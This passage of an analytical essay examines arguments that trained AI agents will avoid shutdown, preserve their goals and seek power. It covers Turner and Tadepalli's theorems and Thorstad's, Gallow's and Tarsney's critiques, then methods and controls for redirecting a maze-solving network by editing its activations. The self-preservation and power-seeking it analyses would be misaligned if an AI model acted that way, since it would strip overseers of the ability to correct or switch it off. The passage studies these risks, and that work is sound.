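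A system can have either property without the other. Suppose a designer rewards one square in the mouse's empty room of 20 by 20 squares, and a training procedure fills in a table of moves that takes the mouse there from any square. Rewarding a different square produces a different table. Of the 400 possible reward placements, 399 send the mouse somewhere other than the upper right corner, so the procedure is highly retargetable away from that corner. But a finished table stores no destination, so sending the mouse to the opposite corner by shortest routes requires changing all 400 entries.

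Suppose an engineer ignores the rewards and always delivers the program whose stored column and row are set to the upper right corner. Permuting the rewards doesn't change which program the engineer delivers, but a tester can redirect that program by changing at most ten bits.

A rule that picks outcomes uniformly at random also satisfies the theorem's condition, although it has no target to change and nothing people would call a goal.

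The two properties overlap in a planner that keeps a list of utilities in memory and picks the best outcome. Swapping two entries in the list both permutes the rule's parameter and makes a small change inside the system. A trained network may not contain such a list. Turner and Tadepalli warn in a footnote that reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily produce networks that are best understood as optimising the reward.

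### The premise that would connect them

Turner and Tadepalli suggest that different rewards would train different internal goals, but they label this as speculation. Any conclusion about goals inside a trained agent depends on this suggestion, which assumes both that the agent represents a goal and acts on it, and that permuting the rewards changes that goal in the corresponding way.

The second claim can be false even if the first is true. Langosco and colleagues' mouse was trained with the cheese always in the corner, so it would have learned to seek the corner whether the reward was for reaching the cheese or the corner.

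Thorstad objects that the speculation goes well beyond what Turner and Tadepalli proved and needs its own detailed argument. He adds that the speculation covers only agents trained by reinforcement learning, and may not extend to agents that think about the reasons for and against being shut down.

The theorem doesn't require internal goals as long as swapping two rewards reliably changes what the trained agent does, but someone then has to show that the swap has this effect for a real training procedure. That experiment might be too dangerous to run on an advanced AI deciding whether to let people switch it off, and the premise about internal goals is one of the few reasons to expect a particular result.

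The fact that new rewards produce new behaviour does not show that the trained system contains a goal. The procedure that fills in tables also responds perfectly to new rewards, yet the tables it produces contain no goal.

### From most permutations to most agents

Even with the extra premise, the theorem only counts the versions of a parameter in each orbit. Thorstad considers two ways to turn this count into a prediction. The first is to apply it to a particular agent, but an agent acts on the values it has, not on permutations of them. Suppose a person can help an old lady, insult her, mug her or murder her, and values helping most. In 18 of the 24 ways to rearrange the four values, a harmful option would rank highest, but this is no reason to expect the person to harm her.

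The second is to apply the count to the agents developers might easily have produced instead. This makes more sense, but it assumes that developers have little control over which agent they get. Suppose 1,000 of the 1,001 versions of a reward function make a player leave the first room, and the developers want it to stay. If they choose a version at random, the player will leave 99.9% of the time. If they get the version they want nine times out of ten, and a random one otherwise, it will leave about 10% of the time. Raising the ratio to a million to one would hardly change that 10%, because it depends on how often the developers fail to get the version they want, which the theorem doesn't estimate.

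The best reply is that designers do lose control of which goal a system learns, as Langosco and colleagues' experiment shows. But the mouse in that experiment learned a goal close to the intended one, not a random one. If goals usually go wrong in this way, we should count only the goals similar enough to the intended one for training to confuse them with it. The share of these goals that favour staying active may be higher or lower than the share in a whole orbit.

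In the later paper *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that such mistakes become less likely as systems grow more capable and train on more varied material. He told GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is good evidence that the model can identify what people would object to, but much weaker evidence about what it would pursue, since a system can describe the intended goal accurately without having it.

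Turner's own criticism concerns the assumption that agents are optimal. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he said that maximising an objective seemed an "unnatural or improper frame" for the properties people want from advanced AI. On his website, TurnTrout, he recommends the 2022 paper over the earlier one for explaining concerns about power-seeking, because it has a chance of applying to realistic agents. But dropping the optimality assumption doesn't answer Thorstad's objection to counting permutations, which applies to both papers.

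### From avoiding shutdown to taking over

Many of these arguments try to support what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called instrumental convergence, the claim that some things, such as resources and staying alive, are useful for so many final goals that a wide range of intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Thorstad points out that agents don't always pursue what would be useful to them. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An argument that AI will permanently disempower humanity needs the even stronger claim that many agents would pursue power to that extreme.

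This doesn't refute Turner and Tadepalli's theorem, which concerns what a rule chooses, not just what would be useful to it. But it weakens the step from avoiding shutdown to seizing resources at other agents' expense, which Turner and colleagues only conjectured in their earlier paper. Thorstad makes the same complaint about *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, a 2023 paper by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar that builds on the earlier model. He thinks it supports claims about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, but not about seeking power. One could answer that avoiding shutdown is worrying enough, since switching off a misbehaving system is the obvious way to stop it.

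Thorstad also questions whether counting outcomes can establish even that much. He imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent does things like counting sheep. The agent can move freely around Dreamland but can never leave. In the original example, the agent could settle in the shutdown state or in one of three other places, and three quarters of rankings favoured avoiding shutdown. If nine Dreamland states replace the shutdown state, three quarters of rankings favour Dreamland instead.

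If real agents would behave this way, designers could make them safe by giving them a Dreamland to enter. If they wouldn't, because a sensible agent would see that the sheep-counting states are all much alike, then the number of states is a poor guide to what an agent will choose. Thorstad has more sympathy for the second answer, but it requires assumptions about what the agent cares about, which the counting argument was supposed to avoid.

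### An agent with random desires

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow grants for the sake of argument that an AI's desires are random, and asks what follows. He imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, that always chooses the act with the highest expected utility. Before learning anything about Sia's desires, we expect every possible outcome to satisfy them equally well. Each outcome is as likely to exceed that expectation as to fall short of it by the same amount, and learning how much Sia wants one outcome gives us no information about how much Sia wants the others.

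If Sia's desires are random, it is equally likely to prefer either act in a single choice between two, even if only one of them gives it more resources. With three or more acts, Sia is somewhat more likely to choose those that leave less to chance, assuming that its desires follow a normal distribution (the familiar bell curve). An uncertain act's expected utility is an average over several outcomes, and averages tend to be less extreme, so the act is less often the best option and less often the worst. If one act has a certain result, another has two equally likely results and a third has four, Sia picks them about 38%, 33% and 29% of the time.

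Gallow's conclusion is closer to Turner and Tadepalli's when Sia makes a series of choices. Suppose Sia is offered a different prize each day for ten days, and the game ends when it takes one. If its desire for each prize follows the same distribution, the first prize is its favourite only one time in ten, so it waits nine times in ten. More generally, Sia tends to make choices that allow more choices later.

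Gallow denies that this amounts to a tendency to survive. Suppose Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of dying. If it survives, it faces the same choice again, for up to ten rounds. Ten of the eleven possible plans begin with playing, so Gallow concludes that, other things being equal, Sia would probably play. He told readers of an earlier draft that two biases affect power-seeking plans in opposite directions, because there may be more such plans but they also tend to leave more to chance. He didn't know which bias would be stronger.

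He does find that Sia often tends to preserve its desires, which matters for retargeting a working system. Suppose Sia can either keep its present desires and then choose between a and b, or adopt new desires that will make it choose a. It may also care whether its desires change, so it has three outcomes to compare: keeping its desires and getting a, keeping them and getting b, and changing them and getting a. If each is equally likely to be its favourite, Sia keeps its desires two times in three. A later paper, *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, disputes the general principle that instrumental rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals.

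Gallow's results depend on the decision Sia faces, and he can't say which decisions a real superintelligence would face most often. But they show that random desires don't automatically lead to everything on Bostrom's list. Gallow also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". People asked to pick a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they probably won't say either.

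### Power as a wider range of options

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) gives the most careful defence of convergence. On the simplest of its four definitions of power, an agent has more power in position A than in position B if from A it can bring about every probability distribution over outcomes that it can from B, and at least one more. An agent that maximises expected utility never does worse in A, whatever its goals, and does better under some goals. Tarsney proves that if the agent's utilities are random, it is more likely to choose A than B.

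This definition suggests an answer to the Dreamland argument. If an agent can enter Dreamland tomorrow as easily as today, staying out today keeps all of Dreamland's outcomes available and adds others, no matter how many kinds of sheep-counting Dreamland contains. Thorstad's example works because the agent has only one chance to enter. Tarsney similarly argues that an agent that survives can usually do nothing and get whatever would have happened without it, though he acknowledges that this is an idealisation.

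Gallow had objected that some definitions make power useful only in a trivial way. If power is the ability to pursue your ends without giving anything up, then it is useful, but only in the way that anything free can be, even birthday candles. Tarsney replies that his results also show when agents would make sacrifices or take risks to gain power. For example, suppose an agent values three outcomes at 1, 0.5 and 0 and currently has an equal chance of each, so its expected utility is 0.5. If it could gain the power to choose any outcome with certainty, it would accept nearly a 50% risk of getting the worst outcome instead.

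Most real choices close off some options while opening others, and then the simple definition often can't rank them. Tarsney proves that no definition of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict what agents with random goals will choose. Suppose there are four outcomes. In one position, an agent can eliminate any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. In the other position, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each. An agent that is happy with everything except one outcome gets:

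eliminating its worst outcome: 1

raising one of the good ones: 1/2 + 1/6 + 1/6 = 5/6

An agent that wants only one outcome gets:

eliminating one of the others: 1/3

raising the one it wants: 1/2

The first agent prefers to eliminate and the second prefers to raise. Permuting their utilities doesn't change these preferences. For example, an agent that hates only the second outcome prefers to eliminate, just as one that hates only the first does. The two agents belong to different orbits, so we can't tell which position agents will tend to choose by counting versions within each orbit. That depends on whether training tends to produce agents that are easy or hard to please.

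The problem shrinks if an agent has a good chance of almost absolute power, because the ability to bring about nearly any outcome is attractive under most goals. In a world with many powerful rivals, where pursuing power is risky and uses up resources, convergence may be of little use for prediction. Tarsney doesn't claim that the goals of real AI systems will be random, so his results don't settle Thorstad's question about how much control developers have. But he points out that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent will seek power would be more than enough to worry about.

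### What survival reveals about a goal

Only a conditional claim survives these objections. If a procedure can be redirected towards many outcomes, most of those outcomes require the agent to stay active, and nobody has much control over which one it is directed towards, then the procedure will probably produce an agent that stays active. This claim does not require the agent to contain a goal.

The claim is still a reason to care whether a finished system is internally retargetable. If a system stores its target in one place, that target can serve as the theorem's parameter. Someone who changed it without understanding what the settings meant would often install a target that the system could reach only by staying active. Wentworth's proposal therefore depends on engineers being able to choose the new target precisely as well as change it.

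Survival is poor evidence of a goal. If Pac-Man picks the outcome with the highest utility, then his avoiding the ghost rules out two of the six ways to assign utilities to death, the cherry and the apple. It doesn't show which fruit he wants, because he has to survive to reach either. It also doesn't show that he wants anything, because a rule that picks endings at random would usually keep him alive too. A tester could learn more by finding whatever inside Pac-Man seems to make him head for the cherry, changing it, and seeing whether he goes just as reliably for the apple.

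## What an experiment must rule out before an edit counts as a change of goal

If a neural network controls Pac-Man, a tester has to change the network's activations, because there is no line of code where they could replace the cherry with the apple. An edit that sends Pac-Man to the apple may work for reasons that have little to do with his goal.

### How to make a steering vector

A common way to edit activations is to add a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers that changes a network's behaviour without retraining it. Turner explains the method with an imaginary maze network that has only two activations. The tester shows the network a maze with cheese in it and records the activations, which are (1, 3). Then the tester removes the cheese from the picture, changes nothing else and records the activations again, which are now (0, 2). The steering vector is the difference:

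v = (1, 3) − (0, 2) = (1, 1)

Later, when the mouse is elsewhere in the maze, the tester runs the network up to the same layer, adds the vector multiplied by a chosen strength, and lets the remaining layers finish:

edited activations = original activations + strength × v

If the original activations are (4, 5), a strength of −1 gives (3, 4) and a strength of 2 gives (6, 7). In the real maze network, the vector has 32,768 numbers.

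At the square where the tester recorded the activations, subtracting the vector only recreates the activations for a maze without cheese. This isn't guaranteed at other squares, so the results there are more informative. The tester compares the network's move probabilities at each square with and without the edit, or runs the mouse from many squares and records where it ends up and how many steps it takes.

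### A new aim or a new belief?

Suppose the mouse ignores the cheese after the tester subtracts the vector. The cheese may no longer attract it, or the network may be acting as if the maze contained no cheese. An edit that sends the mouse to the upper right corner may give it a new target, or it may make the network register cheese in that corner. In the second case, the mouse is still after cheese but is wrong about where it is.

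Psychologists use outcome devaluation to separate aims from beliefs in animals. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for sucrose pellets, then paired the pellets with illness so that the rats came to dislike them. The pairing didn't change what the rats knew about how to get pellets. When the rats had the lever again, they pressed it less, whereas rats pressing out of habit would have carried on as before. Pressing had never brought them pellets they disliked, so they must have combined what they knew about the lever with what they had since learned about the pellets.

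The lever must deliver no food during the test, because otherwise even a rat with no goal could learn from the bad pellets to stop pressing. Offering a choice of levers also helps, since a rat might press less simply because it feels unwell. *A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure* reports an experiment in which rats had two levers that had delivered different foods. The experimenters let the rats eat their fill of one food, then tested them with both levers delivering nothing. The rats pressed the lever for that food less than the other lever.

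*The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes a companion test that changes the belief but not the value. The experimenter gives the animal the food whether or not it presses. The food is as good as before, but pressing no longer affects whether the animal gets it, and the animal presses less.

To run a devaluation test on the mouse, experimenters could train it with two foods, cheese and a nut, and a signal that the cheese has spoiled, such as a green tint. They should teach it the signal in open rooms and test it in mazes, so that it can't rely on a separate habit for mazes with green cheese. They should keep the weights fixed during the test to prevent new learning, just as withholding food does in tests with rats. For a language model, they could copy an experiment in *Impairments in goal-directed action and reversal learning*. Participants learned that tilting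 a vending machine left or right produced different outcomes, were told that one outcome was now worth fewer credits, and then chose without feedback.

The same test can show what an edit has changed. Suppose a mouse's program stores the location and value of each food and heads for the more valuable one. The cheese is worth 2 and lies in the upper right corner, while the nut is worth 1 and lies in the lower left. An edit that swaps the values and an edit that swaps the locations both send the mouse to the lower left, by the same route. They come apart when the cheese spoils and its value falls to 0:

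| Edit | Where the mouse goes | Where it goes if the cheese spoils |
|---|---|---|
| None | Upper right | Lower left |
| Swap the values | Lower left | Lower left |
| Swap the locations | Lower left | Upper right |

If an edit swaps the values of the cheese and the nut, the mouse is now seeking the nut, so spoiling the cheese makes no difference. If an edit swaps where the mouse expects to find them, it is still seeking cheese but in the wrong corner, and it leaves for the other corner once it no longer wants cheese. A maze network trained only on fresh cheese has no input that could indicate the cheese had spoiled, so testers would have to lower the cheese's value another way or train a different network.

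### A push in one direction

An edit might also make the mouse more likely to move up and right, wherever it is. In an empty room, the mouse would then reach the upper right corner from every square, just as it would if that corner were its new target. Turner found such a case when he took a vector from one maze and used it in another. The mouse didn't quite reach the corner, and the vector seemed to make it go up and then right.

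A tester can tell the two explanations apart by adding an obstacle that the mouse can get round only by moving against the push. Suppose the mouse starts at (0,0), the lower left corner of a room of 5 by 5 squares, and follows the rule "go up if you can, otherwise go right if you can, otherwise stop". It climbs the first column and crosses the top row to (4,4). If the tester blocks the square at (2,4), the mouse stops at (1,4), because it can't go up or right. A mouse with (4,4) as its target would step down, pass under the block and continue to the corner.

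A real network chooses moves with some randomness, so a push might eventually get the mouse past one blocked square by luck. Longer detours make this less likely. Corners are also poor targets for such a test, because a mouse that keeps going up and right has to end up in the top-right corner. A target in the middle of the room is better, because a simple push will carry the mouse past it.

### Activations outside the normal range

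Training shapes how a network behaves on activations that occur in ordinary runs, and an edit may produce others. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows how easily this happens. Suppose a network has two activations, and the pair always lies within a distance of 1 from (0, 0). Both (1, 0) and (0, 1) can occur. If a tester combines the first number of (1, 0) with the second number of (0, 1), the result is (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from (0, 0) and never occurs without the edit.

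Grant and colleagues found that three common editing methods all produced activations outside the network's usual range. The results may still be right, since the difference does no harm if later layers ignore it. But the edit may activate parts of the network that are normally inactive, or change behaviour in situations nobody has tested. As a partial remedy, they add a penalty that keeps edited activations closer to normal ones. In one experiment on a language model, this reduced the difference without making the edits less accurate.

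If an edit changes the mouse's target only at strengths that take the activations far outside their usual range, the tester learns little about how the mouse normally chooses where to go. Turner tried strengths from 0.5 to 20 in one maze, and at 20 the network's choice of moves no longer made sense.

### An edit through an unused pathway

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, constructed a small network in which an edit works perfectly and still misleads. The network copies its input, x, to its output by way of three hidden units:

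hidden units = (x, 0, x)

output = 0 × first unit + 2 × second unit + 1 × third unit

The third unit carries the signal. The first changes with the input but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output, but it is always 0.

Suppose the input is 1 and a tester wants the network to behave as if the input were 5. The tester uses activation patching, which copies some feature of the activations from another run, in this case the sum of the first two hidden units. This sum is 1 when the input is 1 and 5 when the input is 5, so the edit adds 2 to each unit. The hidden units change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The third unit, which still holds a 1, is the one that carries the input to the output, but the tester might wrongly conclude that the first two units do.

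Makelov and colleagues then looked for this effect in GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI. They gave it sentences in which, for example, Mary and John go to a shop and John gives something to someone, and the model should name Mary as the recipient. An automatic search found a direction in one layer along which patching reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7% on average. But patching the whole layer, which should have copied any useful information there, slightly strengthened that preference. When they removed the part of the direction that the rest of the network ignores, the reduction fell from 46.7% to 13.5%. They did the same at a place where they had other evidence that the model passes on the information it uses to choose the name, and there the reduction fell only from 140.7% to 127.5%. A reduction above 100% means that the average preference reversed.

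Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that genuine representations often overlap with directions that later layers ignore, so losing some of the effect does not show that a representation is illusory. In the three-unit network, everyone agrees that the third unit carries the signal, but when Wu and colleagues apply the removal test to it, the edit changes the output from 1 to only 1.8, a fifth of the full change.

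That figure depends on leaving the remaining direction at its reduced length. If one scales it back to full length, as patching along a direction normally requires, the output is 5 again. But the misleading direction then passes the test too, so this network is too small to show whether the test works. Makelov and colleagues call the distinction between the directions artificial in this example, because one could redescribe the hidden layer so that the two swap roles. They think such a redescription would be much less natural in a real language model, where it would mean mixing activations from different components.

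Wu and colleagues also note that the edit to the GPT-2 layer made the model switch names in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several parts of a network may contribute to the same decision, so a part can matter even if changing it alone doesn't reverse the decision. The comparison with patching the whole layer is harder to explain away, and it suggests a check for the mouse. If an edit to one part of the network redirects the mouse, the tester should also copy in that part's complete activations from a run in which the mouse was heading for the new place. If copying them has no effect, the edit probably isn't using the network's ordinary way of choosing a destination.

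### An edit that contains the answer

The steering vector has 32,768 numbers. A table with one of five moves for each of 400 squares takes at most 1,200 bits, so even at one bit per number, the vector could hold more than 25 such tables. It could therefore contain a route to the new target. This is less likely if the vector comes from subtracting two recordings than if an automatic search adjusts it until the mouse does what the tester wants. In either case, the tester can check by keeping the vector fixed and moving the maze's walls, because a stored route will then stop working.

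A positive result can also come from how the tester interprets the activations. Researchers who claim that a network runs a certain algorithm need a translation between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables. They test it by changing a variable, translating the change back into activations and checking whether the network's output changes as the algorithm's would. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that almost any network passes this test for almost any algorithm if there is no limit on how complicated the translation can be.

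For example, suppose a mouse stands in the middle of a corridor with cheese at one end. One end is red and the other is blue. The mouse's network heads for the cheese whatever the colours, but it has a different pattern of activations for each of the four possible layouts. Someone proposes that the mouse first chooses a colour to aim for and then goes to the end of that colour:

| Pattern | Cheese | Red end | Mouse goes | Supposed aim |
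|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Left | Left | Left | Red |
| B | Left | Right | Left | Blue |
| C | Right | Left | Right | Blue |
| D | Right | Right | Right | Red |

To change the supposed aim from red to blue in pattern A, the tester looks for the pattern in which the red end is still on the left but the aim is blue, which is pattern C. When the tester writes pattern C into the network, the mouse goes right, to the blue end. All such edits succeed because each one gives the network the activations it would have if the cheese were at the other end, but the results make the mouse seem to have a retargetable preference for colours.

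The theorem assumes that the possible inputs can be listed, that no layer loses information about the input, and that every layer can lead to every output. It also assumes that the network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order and can do the task. Sutter and colleagues tested language models that could not do the task because they had random weights and had learned nothing. The task involved two names, like the one Makelov and colleagues used. A sufficiently flexible translation still made the models' outputs match the algorithm's in 100% of tests.

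However, the translation failed when they trained it on some names and tested it on others. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) gives this as the main reply to the theorem. It accepts that the network implements the algorithm in a minimal sense, but holds that a good explanation should also predict what the network will do with new inputs. If the tester paints one end of the corridor green, we can still predict the mouse's behaviour from "the mouse goes to the cheese", but not from the table above, because it has no row for that case.

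Another reply is to allow only linear translations, which can rotate and stretch the activations but can't rearrange them arbitrarily. This restriction helps, but Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features* that it isn't enough. They found a linear translation under which the gender of a sentence's subject controlled whether a language model preferred a singular or a plural verb, as if English required "the man is" but "the woman are". The translation joined a direction that distinguishes men from women to an unrelated direction that influences verbs.

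In a less absurd case, they edited the apparent "carry the one" step in a model that adds two-digit numbers. Such an edit should change the answer to 27 + 64 from 91 to 81, and these edits often worked. But completely removing the two directions involved lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random pairs of directions left it at about 99.1%. The edit could therefore control the answer through directions that the model hardly needed for addition, although other parts of the model may have compensated for their removal.

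### What a failed edit shows

An edit can fail even if the network contains a goal. The tester may have edited the wrong layer or made the edit too weak, or the network may store its target in several places and behave differently only if all of them change. Editing a single layer did not change the behavior of Arghal and colleagues' language model, but some edits that covered every layer did.

*The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward* explains that rats that learn to press a lever for food while hungry don't press less as soon as they are no longer hungry. They press less only after eating the food in that state. Someone who changed a rat's hunger and saw no effect might wrongly conclude that it was pressing out of habit, when the change hadn't yet altered the value that guided its pressing. Similarly, an edit may alter something connected to a network's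 target without altering the part that guides its moves.

The more often the method succeeds when there is a goal to find, the more a failure counts as evidence that there is none. Testers can estimate its success rate by trying it on networks into which they have built a separate target. Suppose they think there is a 50% chance that the mouse's network has such a target, and that the method never appears to succeed on a network without one. A failure then lowers that probability to about 17% if the method finds built-in targets eight times out of ten, but only to about 47% if it finds them one time in ten.

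The amount of training matters too. According to *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, devaluing a reward changes rats' behavior after moderate training but not after extensive training. If networks change in a similar way, a failed edit at the end of training doesn't show that the network had no separate goal earlier.

### Controls

A tester who reports that an edit has changed a network's goal should include at least these comparisons:

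- **Random edits of equal size.** If these redirect the mouse as well, the steering vector is nothing special. They are a lenient comparison, though, because a random direction among 32,768 dimensions barely overlaps with any particular direction the network uses. A vector made from two mazes that differ in something irrelevant is a stricter one.
- **Edits within the normal range.** The tester records activations from many ordinary runs and checks that the edited ones fall among them, lowering the strength if necessary.
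- **New obstacles.** These should force the mouse to move away from the new target before it can reach it.
- **New targets.** The tester uses the same method to aim at places that played no part in developing it, names each one beforehand and reports the misses.
- **Measured loss of competence.** The tester compares how often the edited mouse reaches its new target, and in how many steps, with how well the unedited mouse reached its old target over similar distances.

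## Two maze agents redirected by editing their activations

Mini and colleagues believe they were the first to pinpoint a representation of a goal inside a trained policy network. The network was one of fifteen that Langosco and colleagues had trained, each with a different limit on how far the cheese could be from the upper right corner. For this network, the cheese was always in a five-by-five region in that corner during training, but it could be anywhere in the test mazes.

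The network has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers. A convolutional layer slides small filters across a picture and does the same arithmetic at every position, so each filter produces a map with the same layout as the picture. Researchers call this map a channel. The network has no memory. Before every move, it receives a new picture of the whole maze and assigns a probability to each of five actions: moving in one of the four directions or staying put.

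Mini and colleagues studied 5,239 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and to the upper right corner fork at some square. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so always predicting "cheese" would be right that often. A formula using three distances was right 82.4% of the time. The mouse is more likely to go for cheese that is near the corner or only a few steps from the fork. It also seems to prefer cheese that is close in a straight line, even when walls make the walk long. The evidence for this last preference is weaker, because it vanished in three of the thirteen networks they compared and reversed in a fourth. The corner's effect is easier to see, because an earlier post by Mini and colleagues about the work shows one maze where the mouse goes four squares out of its way for cheese, and another where it won't go two squares for cheese that is further from the corner.

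They conclude that the network has several goals and that the situation determines which one it pursues. If so, an edit might redirect the mouse's pursuit of cheese without changing its attraction to the corner.

### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

About halfway through the network are 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of numbers, for a total of 32,768 activations. Peli Grietzer, one of the team, noticed that channel 55 had positive values where the cheese was and negative values elsewhere. If he moved the cheese in the picture, the positive patch moved with it. When he set the whole channel to zero, the mouse became slightly less likely to go for the cheese, and he saw no other effect. The team eventually picked out, by eye, eleven channels that tracked the cheese.

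To check that these eleven channels carry the cheese's location and little else, Mini and colleagues ran the network on a second maze, copied the channels' values, and wrote them into the network while it was running on the first. If the channels encode only the cheese's location, values from a maze with cheese in the same place should change nothing, however different its walls are. Values from a maze with cheese elsewhere should make the mouse act as if the cheese had moved there.

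Across 200 mazes, the swap changed the most likely action at the fork in 40% of cases when the second maze had its cheese somewhere else, and in 11% when the cheese was in the same place. There is no reason to expect the first figure to be 100%, because the other location may lie down the same branch or be too far away to affect the mouse's choice, and the remaining 117 channels still come from the original maze. The second figure should have been close to zero if the eleven channels carried only the cheese's location, so they seem to carry other information too.

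Another comparison gives a weaker result. The team averaged the change in action probabilities over every free square of 30 mazes, and repeated the swap with eleven channels chosen at random from the rest:

| Channels swapped | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| The eleven that track the cheese | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| Eleven others | 0.60% | 0.54% |

As the team expected, the location of the cheese mattered only for the chosen channels. But swapping those channels changed the mouse's behaviour more than swapping the others even when the cheese hadn't moved. The team acknowledges that it may have picked channels that happen to strongly influence behaviour in general. Averaging over all squares can also hide a few large changes at forks among hundreds of corridor squares where the mouse has only one sensible way to go.

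### Moving one number

If the network uses channel 55 to determine where the mouse goes, moving the channel's patch of positive activations should redirect the mouse. Mini and colleagues set a single activation in the channel to +5.5, at the position corresponding to their chosen target, then ran the remaining layers. The mouse often went to the target and ignored the real cheese.

Picking one activation out of 32,768 (2¹⁵) takes 15 bits. Seven of these select the channel and eight select the position in its grid, so once a tester has found channel 55, each new target takes only eight bits. The grid is coarser than the maze, which measures up to 25 by 25 squares, so each position covers a little more than two squares. The strength of the edit adds a few more bits, but the team tuned it on one maze and then used the same value in others.

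The eight bits in the edit can't specify a route through a maze. The walls differ from maze to maze, and the mouse has to turn in several directions to reach most places, so a constant push up or to the right would soon leave it stuck. When the edit works, the network must be finding the way. That distinguishes this result from many false positives in steering experiments. The network recomputes channel 55 from each new picture, so the tester has to overwrite the same activation before every move.

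The edit is reliable when the chosen place is in the upper right of the maze and less reliable elsewhere. In some mazes, it doesn't change the mouse's most likely path at all. For the largest mazes, one of the team guessed, without running the numbers, that editing about eleven activations would succeed around 50% of the time for the upper left corner and 14% for the lower right. The mouse starts in the lower left and normally heads for the upper right, and it tends to keep going there even when an edit aims it somewhere far from that route.

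The eleven channels also differ in their effects. Mini and colleagues report that editing channel 88 has much the same effect as editing channel 55, but editing channel 42 affects the mouse only in certain parts of the maze.

### How far the mouse could be sent

To measure this over whole mazes, the team needed a score that didn't punish distant squares merely for being distant. These mazes have no loops, so there is exactly one shortest path from the start to any square. If that path has t moves, and the network gives the correct moves probabilities p₁ to pₜ, then:

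normalised path probability = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₜ)^(1/t)

This is the geometric mean of the probabilities. Suppose a square is four moves away and the network gives the correct moves probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3. Their product, about 0.22, is the chance that the mouse walks straight there, and its fourth root is 0.68. A path of forty moves with the same mixture of probabilities would also score 0.68.

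Mini and colleagues removed the cheese, aimed the mouse at every square in turn and averaged the scores. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, editing channel 55 alone gave 0.647, and editing all eleven channels gave 0.695. The score describes a single move, so the difference compounds over a path. On a 20-move path that scores 0.647, the mouse would walk to its target without a pause or wrong step about once in 6,000 attempts, compared with about once in 1,400 at 0.695. A mouse that pauses or strays but still arrives counts as a failure here, so the score doesn't measure how often the mouse reached its target.

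It also means little without a baseline. The unedited mouse scores well at squares on or near its usual route from the lower left to the upper right, because it passes that way anyway, and worse at squares further off. The team also tried putting real cheese on each square without editing any activations. This drew the mouse more strongly than any of their edits did, so they infer that the network also tracks cheese through circuits they hadn't found. They show both comparisons as coloured maps without averages, so readers can't work out how much of the gap between no edit and real cheese the edits closed.

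Their appendix shows how the effect changes with distance from the usual route. When they edited the seven most effective channels, the score was roughly 0.9 for squares on the route, under 0.3 for squares 25 steps off it and about 0.2 beyond that. On average, the edit raised the score at every distance, by up to about five times near the route and by less further away.

Scores also fell as mazes grew. But Turner, who supervised the project, earlier had the impression that the mouse was harder to redirect in small mazes, and couldn't explain why. Both could be true, because most squares in a small maze are near the usual route, so the mouse may score well whether or not anyone edits the network.

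### Two vectors that work in one direction only

The team first tried a cruder edit with the cheese vector, a steering vector made by comparing the network's activations on a maze with and without its cheese. In a test on 100 mazes, subtracting this vector at every step made the mouse much less likely to turn towards the cheese at the fork. Using random numbers of similar size instead made its behaviour somewhat incoherent, so the vector does more than disrupt the network.

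If the vector represented how much the mouse wants cheese, adding it should make the mouse want cheese more, but adding it had no effect. Grietzer suggested that the vector concerns what the mouse can see. On his account, subtracting it signals to the later layers that a certain spot is empty. Adding it signals that cheese is definitely there, which makes no difference to a network that can already see the cheese.

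His suggestion predicts that a vector from one maze will work in another only if the cheese is in about the same place. The vector did transfer when the cheese was within about two squares of its original position, whatever the layout of the walls, and otherwise had no effect. In an appendix, Mini and colleagues accordingly write that subtracting the vector "probably removes the ability to see cheese at a location". Subtracting the vector and deleting the cheese from the picture lead to the same behaviour in two of the mazes they show but not in a third, so they call the account an important approximation and "not the whole story".

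A reader of the original post asked what happens when the cheese vector is subtracted at other layers, since Turner and his colleagues had reported results from only one. The reader reasoned that subtracting the vector from the picture itself would obviously just erase the cheese. Subtracting it in later layers should do the same as long as the network is still identifying what the picture contains, and should stop working at the layer where the network begins to plan its moves.

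The second vector sends the mouse to the upper right corner. Grietzer had noticed that the mouse is more drawn to the corner when it can get all the way there, so Turner made the vector from two versions of a maze, one with an extra corridor to the extreme corner and one without. Adding the vector in 100 mazes made the mouse more likely to choose the branch leading to the corner. Subtracting it didn't make this less likely, and Turner didn't know why.

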